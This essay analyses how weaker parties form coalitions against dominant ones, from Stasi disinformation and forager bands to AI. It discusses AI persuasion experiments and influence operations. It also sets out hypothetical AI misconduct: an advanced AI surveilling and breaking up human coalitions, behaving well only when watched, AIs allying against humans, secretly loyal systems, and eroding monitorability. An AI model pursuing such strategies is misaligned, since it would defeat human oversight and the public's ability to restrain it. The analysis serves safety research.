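The Stasi watched its opponents and also had a policy of turning them against one another, called *Zersetzung* (decomposition). According to LAkD (2025), it adopted the policy in the mid-1970s, when Western observers were watching East Germany more closely and the government wanted its repression to look less brutal.

The Stasi-Mediathek, an online archive of Stasi documents, reproduces the 1976 directive that set out the policy. Officers were to create and exploit differences among opponents to splinter, paralyse, disorganise and isolate them. They could do this before a group became active against the state. One recommended method was to ruin a person's reputation by mixing true, checkable facts with false claims that were believable and impossible to disprove. Another was to arrange failures at work to undermine the person's confidence.

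Mixing truth with lies defeats the checks that people normally apply to gossip. A listener who verifies one part of the story becomes more likely to believe the rest. Several informers can also repeat the same lie while appearing unconnected, so comparing their accounts makes the lie more convincing.

Mild mistrust of one man can be enough to stop a coalition. If a rumour lowers the other five hunters' estimate of the chance that he will join from 70 to 50 percent, each of them puts the chance of success at about 78 percent. That is just short of the 80 percent each needs before he will join, so all five stay at home.

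Stasi-Mediathek's *Plan zur Zersetzung zum OV "Virus"* shows how officers applied the policy to a church peace group in the Pankow district of Berlin. The August 1983 plan called for 25 to 30 Stasi students to attend public meetings in teams of five. They were to argue aggressively and put the group's leading members on the defensive, in the hope that other visitors would stop coming.

The officers also planned to damage a marriage. The husband had already discovered one affair by his wife, and an informer was to tell him "man to man" about another alleged one. A second informer, posing as a Jehovah's Witness, was to visit older parishioners and use photographs while talking about the wife's adultery and the group's loose living. The officers hoped the parishioners would then complain to the church.

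The group almost stopped working, which the archive counts as a short-term success for the Stasi. The plan is better evidence of the officers' intentions than of which measures worked, since the group might have declined anyway. In the autumn of 1989, its most active members joined other opposition movements. The Stasi had broken up one coalition without changing what these people wanted, and they could form another when conditions improved.

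### False signals of support

A ruler can also mislead people about how many others are on his side. If six of the ten people in an online discussion oppose him, a reader may conclude that most people do. If he adds 20 fake supporters, his opponents make up only 6 of 30. He couldn't do this in a camp where everybody knows everybody, but strangers online have no easy way to count real people.

A hunter who is secretly loyal to the stronger man can also pretend to support the other side. He might promise to join the attack and then stay away, so the others would arrive with three men when they expected four.

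Making the opposition look small doesn't always discourage people from joining it. In *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Cantoni and colleagues asked university students in Hong Kong whether they planned to join a protest march and how many others they expected to go. They then told some of the students, truthfully, what others were planning. Students who learned that more people planned to go than they had thought became less likely to go, and those who learned that fewer did became more likely. Many may have felt that a large march didn't need them. For these students, faking a weak opposition could have backfired. Attacking a violent man is different because having too few attackers means disaster, but a free rider may still stay home if he thinks the others have enough men.

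AI removes one cost of inventing supporters, that of paying people to write their posts, though this cost was never very high. At a minute each, 448 million posts would take about 3,700 full-time employees a year to write, which a large government can easily afford. Paying people to maintain convincing false identities for months and reply to whoever speaks to them costs much more.

Schroeder and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* that AI agents could together enter a community, adapt to its members and create a false appearance of consensus. Each agent would have a lasting identity and remember earlier conversations. The warning is based on what such systems could do, and the article does not measure a real campaign's effect on beliefs.

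A controversial experiment in 2025 showed that AI personas can pass as people. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some under invented identities such as a trauma counsellor. According to the researchers' draft, users never suggested that AI might have written the comments, which were several times more persuasive than typical human ones. The researchers decided not to publish after complaints about the deception, so this evidence is weaker than a finished paper.

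Real-world influence campaigns have had mixed results. In October 2026, The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the company had banned accounts behind two of them. The Russian operators set up a sham research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know who they were working for, and used ChatGPT to forge documents that looked like leaks. A few of the false claims spread widely enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and published nearly 100 articles under their names, but their AI-written social media comments seem to have attracted little notice.

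An official denial shows that a claim spread, but it doesn't show that people believed it. Still, the contrast suggests that even many comments have little effect without readers. An organisation with real employees was behind the Russian campaign's forgeries, and the Iranian articles appeared in about a dozen outlets that already had readers.

### Persuasion by AI

A ruler might persuade people that he isn't so bad, instead of misleading them about one another. A small change of opinion can be enough to keep them from joining an attack. The hunters value a successful attack at 4, and at 84 percent they are only slightly better off joining. A hunter who is persuaded that getting rid of the strongest man is worth 3 does better to stay at home.

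The largest experiments suggest that AI can change people's opinions in a single conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and giving it the right instructions made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual had a much smaller effect.

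A detailed profile of each citizen may help a ruler choose whom to talk to, but in these experiments it did little to make the conversation more persuasive. The most persuasive models worked by supplying a great deal of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Research on voters has found similar results. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025), people discussed a candidate with an AI that argued for one side. Likely Trump voters moved about 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

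The effects fade, and in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, only about 40 percent of the change remained a month after a conversation with one of the models. A ruler would therefore have to repeat the conversation, and people outside an experiment can end the chat or talk to someone else. His opponents can also use the same models. But these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so they may underestimate what current models can do.

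Both experiments also concerned opinions about candidates and policies. A man whose meat the bully took last night has direct evidence of the theft, so an AI would probably have much more difficulty persuading him than people who have only heard about it.

### When people stop believing anyone

Rose Hadshar, who studies AI and the concentration of power at the research group Forethought, worries that powerful people could use AI to hide the truth and prevent the public from coordinating a response. In a podcast interview with Hadshar recorded in December 2025, Zershaaneh Qureshi objected that people who know they may be talking to a ruler's machine might ignore it. Hadshar granted that if AI sources became extremely unreliable, people might stop using them and so avoid some of the worst outcomes.

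But she doubts that the sources will be bad enough for that. People learned which websites to trust, and she expects them to form similar habits with AI. She also thinks that too much will be happening too quickly for journalists and judges to keep up without AI to filter it. A moderately biased filter that people still find useful would then be more dangerous than one that is obviously dishonest.

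General distrust can help the strongest man against the hunters. They have to believe one another's complaints and promises before they can act, while he may need them only to do nothing. But he needs his own supporters to believe that he will reward them, and people to take his warnings about enemies seriously. A ruler who depends on many active supporters therefore loses more from distrust than one who depends on few.

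Manipulation can also make his predictions less accurate. King and colleagues suggest that Chinese leaders benefit from leaving the balance of praise and criticism alone, because that balance helps them judge how well local officials are doing. If a ruler fills the internet with invented supporters, he has to separate them from real ones before he can use people's posts to predict who will oppose him. His propaganda office may know which accounts it created, but it won't know which real people have started to repeat the praise because they think everyone else means it.

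## Whether an advanced AI could stop opposing coalitions from forming

The strongest man in the camp of thirty can be in only one place at a time, and he has to sleep. An AI system that read most people's messages, forecast who would side with whom and talked to millions of people at once would not have these limits. If weaker people restrain stronger ones by forming coalitions against them, such a system might be very hard to restrain.

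1. Weaker people restrained strong individuals by means of talk that those individuals could not control.
2. An advanced AI could reach, predict and shape most human communication.
3. It could therefore stop a coalition against it at an early stage.
4. The threat of a coalition, which made cooperation pay for strong humans, would therefore not bear on it.

No author seems to have made the whole argument in print. The first step comes from Boehm and Wrangham, who were writing about men in foraging bands. Parts of the second appear in two papers on AI. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that AI systems loyal to a leader could help a government with surveillance, censorship, propaganda and the targeting of opponents. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues that AI might give states so much influence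 over culture and behaviour that people would find it harder to coordinate. The claim that an AI could reach *most* communication goes further than either paper, and the last two steps are inferences.

"Advanced" AI here means, roughly following Forethought, AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence.

### Where the steps are weak

The argument's first step is too broad. The Ju/'hoansi usually criticised people within earshot, and the female chimpanzees at Arnhem limited their alpha without language. Secrecy matters when the target could use a warning to save himself. A company that plans to retire a chatbot can announce the date in public, because the chatbot can't do anything about it. The argument therefore applies only to an AI that could act on what it learned.

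An AI could also complete the second step and fail at the third. The Stasi knew exactly where the Leipzig march would be and still didn't stop it. To break up a coalition, an AI would need to know who its members were and have some way to arrest, bribe, mislead or frighten them. Persuading members or planting mistrust among them requires only a way to communicate, so an AI could probably do both before it controlled any soldiers or machines.

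The fourth step doesn't require the AI to stop every coalition. Suppose a strong man gains 1 a year by taking more than his share, and would lose 20 if a coalition killed him. If bullying gives him a 10 percent chance of being killed each year, it is worth 1 − 2 = −1 to him, and he does better to behave. If he can cut the chance to 1 percent, bullying is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. He gains from bullying as long as the yearly risk is below 5 percent.

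Nobody has the numbers needed to make the same calculation for an AI. Those numbers depend on what the AI wants and how much it would lose if people switched it off. Cooperation may also be worthwhile for reasons unrelated to threats, as when a hunter shares meat because he will need someone else's next week.

### Fear of the group and the origin of conscience

Fear of a coalition can make a man hesitate to take his neighbour's meat. Boehm and Wrangham claim that over many generations it also changed what people are like. In *The Execution Hypothesis for the Evolution of a Morality of Fairness*, Wrangham (2021) argues that men who could conspire to kill an alpha could kill anyone else too, and that they used this power against people who broke the group's norms. People who cared about their reputation and felt uneasy about breaking rules were then more likely to survive and have children.

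On this account, guilt, shame and embarrassment are partly self-protective, because someone who visibly feels them is easier to believe when he denies having challenged the group. Wrangham finds the same caution in ordinary moral judgment. People prefer harm caused by inaction to harm caused by action, and they avoid touching a person who is being harmed. Both tendencies leave them less open to blame.

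He applies the theory only to what he calls a morality of fairness, which concerns duty and obligation. Compassion and concern for others belong to a morality of sympathy, which he thinks is much older, since other animals show elements of it. In his scenario, the group's norms served the men in the alliance and did not have to be kind, so they could forbid murder and also require women to submit to men. Executions would have favoured people who conformed to whatever the alliance wanted.

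Wrangham acknowledges that any evolutionary explanation of morality is speculative, because behaviour leaves no fossils. His own also depends on disputed evidence for self-domestication. The biologist Richard Alexander proposed that war favoured the groups whose members cooperated best, although he too gave punishment and reputation an important role. Wrangham objects that chimpanzees die in fights between groups about as often as hunter-gatherers do, so war can't easily explain why only humans have this kind of morality.

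If the execution hypothesis is right, a strong man today has inherited some restraint from people who feared their neighbours. An AI has no such ancestors, and developers instead train it by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers so that its output scores better, first at predicting text and later on ratings and tests. Wrangham does not discuss AI, so this contrast is an inference from his theory.

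Training resembles punishment in some ways, since developers penalise behaviour they dislike. But executing a bully only stops him from passing on his character, whereas training changes the system itself. Developers can try to train an AI to care about people as well as obey them. It also learns from a great deal of human writing, much of it about right and wrong. So an AI might acquire good values in a very different way from the one Wrangham describes.

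An advanced AI might also learn to behave well only where developers can see it. Wrangham's theory raises a similar problem for people. He concludes that, on his account and on Alexander's, an agent should follow a moral rule unless she is confident she can escape the consequences of breaking it. A man who leaves meat alone out of fear, rather than because he cares about his neighbour, will take it once he is sure that nobody can punish him.

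An AI that cared about people would treat them well even if no coalition could threaten it. For an AI that didn't, the threat of a coalition would be a second line of defence. The four steps suggest that this defence could fail, but they give no reason to expect that an AI will want to dominate anyone.

### Assistants with access to email and accounts

An AI can listen only to conversations it has access to, but many people have recently begun giving AI systems access to their affairs. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in the United States in September 2026. According to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), it can send emails, fill out forms and negotiate for its user, who can message it through WhatsApp. OpenAI followed with agents called Dots. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that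 each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Both products can see emails, logins and calendar events (Parvez, 2026, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*).

One use OpenAI suggests in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* is spotting a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helping rearrange the shifts. An assistant that does this has to know who is coming, when, and who is in charge, which are the same things a ruler would want to know about a protest.

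An assistant's access extends to people who never signed up for it. Time's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) describes internal instructions under which Muse maps its users' contacts, including those who don't use it. Suppose 30 percent of people have an assistant that can read their messages. A conversation between two people stays private only if neither has one, which happens 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of the time. A group chat among six people stays private only 0.7⁶ = 12 percent of the time. Assistants could therefore read most of the group chats in which people make plans, even if most people refused to use one.

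The assistants each work for their own user, although this calculation treats them as one listener. Meta says that Muse runs on a dedicated, secure virtual machine that also holds the user's data, and a Dot asks for approval before it takes sensitive actions. Nothing in these reports suggests that anyone uses the products to look for opposition. To hear what all the assistants hear, a single party would have to control the systems of all the rival companies that run them, because each company has access to only some of the conversations. Otherwise, the assistants themselves would have to share a purpose their users knew nothing about.

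There would probably be enough copies of an advanced AI to listen to all the world's gossip. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could run at least a billion copies of a system equal to a human worker, if they use computing power as efficiently as a brain. If everyone gossiped in pairs, and as much as the Americans who wore recorders, around 145 million copies working day and night could listen to all of it. The AI would be limited by access, since much gossip happens where there is no microphone.

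### An AI that serves a few people

An AI could help prevent coalitions from forming without having any ambitions of its own. A Forethought report examines the risk that a head of state, a general or the chief executive of an AI company could use AI to seize power. It argues that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. If AI systems do these people's jobs and obey one person, that person no longer needs anyone else's support.

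Replacing human soldiers with machines threatens a different part of the coalition than surveillance does. A ruler's own supporters are often best placed to remove him, as in Myerson's model. With machine soldiers, he faces fewer people who could turn on him together.

Copies of one system may also make the same choice. Suppose a coup needs the obedience of twenty commanders, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of obeying. The chance that all twenty obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If twenty copies of one AI command the troops, and that AI has a 90 percent chance of obeying, the chance that they all obey may be close to 90 percent. But if developers have trained the system well enough to refuse, every copy refuses, which could prevent the coup.

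So it matters whom the system is trained to obey. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government buys robot soldiers during a crisis and has them trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority. In another, a chief executive has replaced his staff with obedient AI, so no human employee is there to object or tell anyone when he orders it to make the next generation of AI secretly loyal to him.

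An AI acting for itself would start from a weaker position than a president or a general, who already has people under his command. It would have to recruit helpers, who would have good reason to doubt that it would reward them later, so an AI that serves a few powerful people looks like the more immediate danger. The two dangers can also occur together. Forethought points out that a leader might stage a coup with AI systems that only pretend to share his goals, and might later lose power to them.

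### Losing influence without a plot

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose power without anyone plotting against them or any AI needing to break up a coalition. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well largely because they depend on them. Wages and salaries make up about 60 percent of US output, and consumers' spending about 70 percent. Governments funded by taxes on workers have a reason to keep those workers healthy, educated and fairly content.

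If AI does most of the work, this reason weakens. A state that taxes the profits of AI companies can ignore its citizens. This can happen without anyone intending it, because firms that insist on human staff lose business to firms that use AI. AI companies can then use their economic power to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder to protect people's jobs through politics.

People might still be free to talk, but their joint action would achieve less. Suppose a strike costs a company 100 a day and meeting the strikers' demand costs it 30, so the company does better to settle. If machines can do four-fifths of the work, the strike costs only 20, and the company does better to wait. The workers then lose even though they have noticed the problem, learned that others mind, agreed on a plan and acted together.

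They may also have trouble agreeing on whom to act against. The camp can name the man who takes its meat, but there may be no single person or system behind a gradual loss of influence. Kulveit and colleagues note that this loss could coincide with rapid economic growth, so that people become richer while they control a shrinking share of the economy. Many might then not object until they had lost most of their power to do anything about it.

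The account is a forecast, and one of its own figures could be taken as evidence against it. Labour's share of US output stayed near 60 percent for over a century, through electricity, cars and computers. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines replaced particular tasks and people could move to harder ones, whereas AI may outperform people at nearly all mental work. People would also keep their votes for some time after losing much of their bargaining power at work, and could use them to tax and redistribute what AI produces. To do so in time, they would have to coordinate, as the six hunters must.

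### Meeting away from devices

People who fear that an AI is listening can leave their phones at home and talk on a walk. A few people could plan a great deal this way. But as with the hunters, the risk of a leak grows with the size of the group, since each new member may mention the plan in an email or near a device.

Whether a small group would be enough depends on who is in it. Six engineers who run a data centre could do more to restrain an AI than a million people without access to one. But an AI could work this out too, and would have most reason to watch those six. If they stopped using their devices, that might itself attract attention, as a hunting trip without the strongest man would.

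Large movements can do without secrecy if enough people join quickly, as the marchers in Leipzig did. An AI would have less time to interfere with a movement that filled the streets in a week than with one that grew over months of private conversations. The marchers were also helped by the government's unwillingness to shoot. An AI that commanded its own security forces might be willing to shoot, or it might be much more reluctant than that government was, depending on how its developers had trained it.

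### Having to succeed every time

A coalition needs to succeed only once, so the party it opposes has to stop every attempt. Suppose an AI detects 99 percent of coalitions before they can act, and half of the others succeed. Each attempt then has a 0.5 percent chance of success, but over a hundred independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 percent.

People who believe that 99 percent of coalitions fail will not make a hundred attempts. If they make only ten, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 percent. The attempts may also not be independent, because an AI that learns from the first few could detect later ones more easily. Unlike killing a man in an ambush, a single success against an AI may not be final, because an AI that runs in many places might survive the loss of one of them.

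If people could keep trying to form a coalition against an AI for centuries, even a very small chance of success on each attempt would add up. An AI that had to hold out only until it no longer needed people would face far fewer attempts.

### Other AIs as allies or rivals

If several AIs have different goals, people might find an ally among them by offering to help one against another. In the earlier example of three men with unequal strengths, the two weaker men often did best by forming an alliance, and something similar can happen with people and AIs.

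Suppose two AIs have strengths of 5 and 4, humanity has a strength of 2, and the winners divide the prize in proportion to strength. If the weaker AI joins the stronger one, it gets 4/9 of the prize, or 44 percent. If it joins humanity and they are sure to win, it gets 4/6, or 67 percent. Humanity is an attractive partner because it would take a smaller share. Even if the weaker AI and humanity have only a 70 percent chance of winning, the weaker AI can expect 47 percent, slightly more than it would get by joining the stronger AI.

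The stronger AI can respond by offering an even split, and the weaker AI then changes sides. Humanity could improve its own offer, but only if it found out in time. Finding out too late is the main worry in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a post about AIs that match or surpass people at most tasks. The post compares humanity to a tribe that tries to play two colonising nations off against each other. The nations hate each other more than they dislike the tribe, but their envoys meet each other far more often than they meet the tribe, so each nation can make a counter-offer before the tribe hears of the change.

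The post also suggests that AIs could settle their differences by building a joint successor that pursued a weighted mixture of their goals. People could not easily join such an agreement unless they could check what the successor would do.

A commenter replied that the post leaves out AIs that care about people to some degree. These AIs would have a natural reason to form a coalition around that shared concern, and the AIs without it might form a weaker coalition in response. The commenter compared the two sides with the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. The disagreement is mostly about whether any of the powerful AIs care about people at all. The post assumes that none do, in which case fast communication would probably favour the AIs. If some do, it could help people too, because a friendly AI could negotiate on their behalf as quickly as the others.

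### Sanctions agreed in advance

The hunters' hardest problem is organising when the strongest man is already dangerous. They could avoid much of this problem by agreeing beforehand on what to do about any man who hits a child or kills a neighbour. If a man then does either, nobody has to propose a target or persuade the others in secret. A hunter who might have given each of the others a 0.6 chance of joining could now give each a 0.9 chance, because everyone knows what custom requires. This raises his estimate of success from 68 to 99 percent.

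Rules for AI could work in the same way. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Developers' rules for their systems would require the AI to refuse to help with a coup, and outsiders would check it for hidden loyalties. People can agree on all of this in public, without a conspiracy, before any AI is powerful enough to interfere. The powerful also have something to gain, because a general who doesn't know who will control the best AI in ten years has a reason to want limits on whoever does.

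An AI that knew the rules could look for ways around them. It might influence the people who write them, or the people who decide whether anyone has broken one. The strongest man in a camp could do something similar by convincing his neighbours that a child he had hurt had simply fallen over. Enforcement can also fail if each official waits for another to act first.

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards on his way to seizing power, but thinks some would be hard for one person to remove, such as limits built into the technology. Anthropic's ban on using Claude to watch Americans was weaker than such limits because it existed only in a contract. Fixed rules are still a better answer to the four-step argument than secret meetings, since they don't depend on keeping anything from the AI, but they have to be in place early.

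### How long an AI would need people

An AI needs electricity, chips and repairs, and people currently provide them. A strong hunter who drives everyone away has to find all his own food, and an AI that harmed the people it relied on could likewise harm itself. This dependence can restrain an AI even without a coalition, because a technician can resign alone. But if the AI can hire a replacement, only a joint refusal will hurt it, and the technicians will need a coalition after all.

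An AI's dependence on human workers may also shrink. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. Robots would have to become much more capable before they could do every job that keeps a data centre running. Until then, an AI that wanted to act against people would have a strong reason to wait, and people would have time to make rules and test the system.

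### Reading the AI's reasoning

Developers have an advantage that no forager had over a bully, because they can often read some of what an AI writes to itself while it works on a task. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that one AI typically monitors another by reviewing both its actions and the text in which it plans them. With an AI's help, the weaker side may therefore learn of a plan in time to act first, as foragers could have done if the strongest man had muttered all his plans aloud.

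The advantage seems to be shrinking. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) cites the institute's May 2026 warning that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode unless someone intervened. The institute has since tested new frontier models before their release, and the results indicate that many properties that allow a monitor to catch a misbehaving AI are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.
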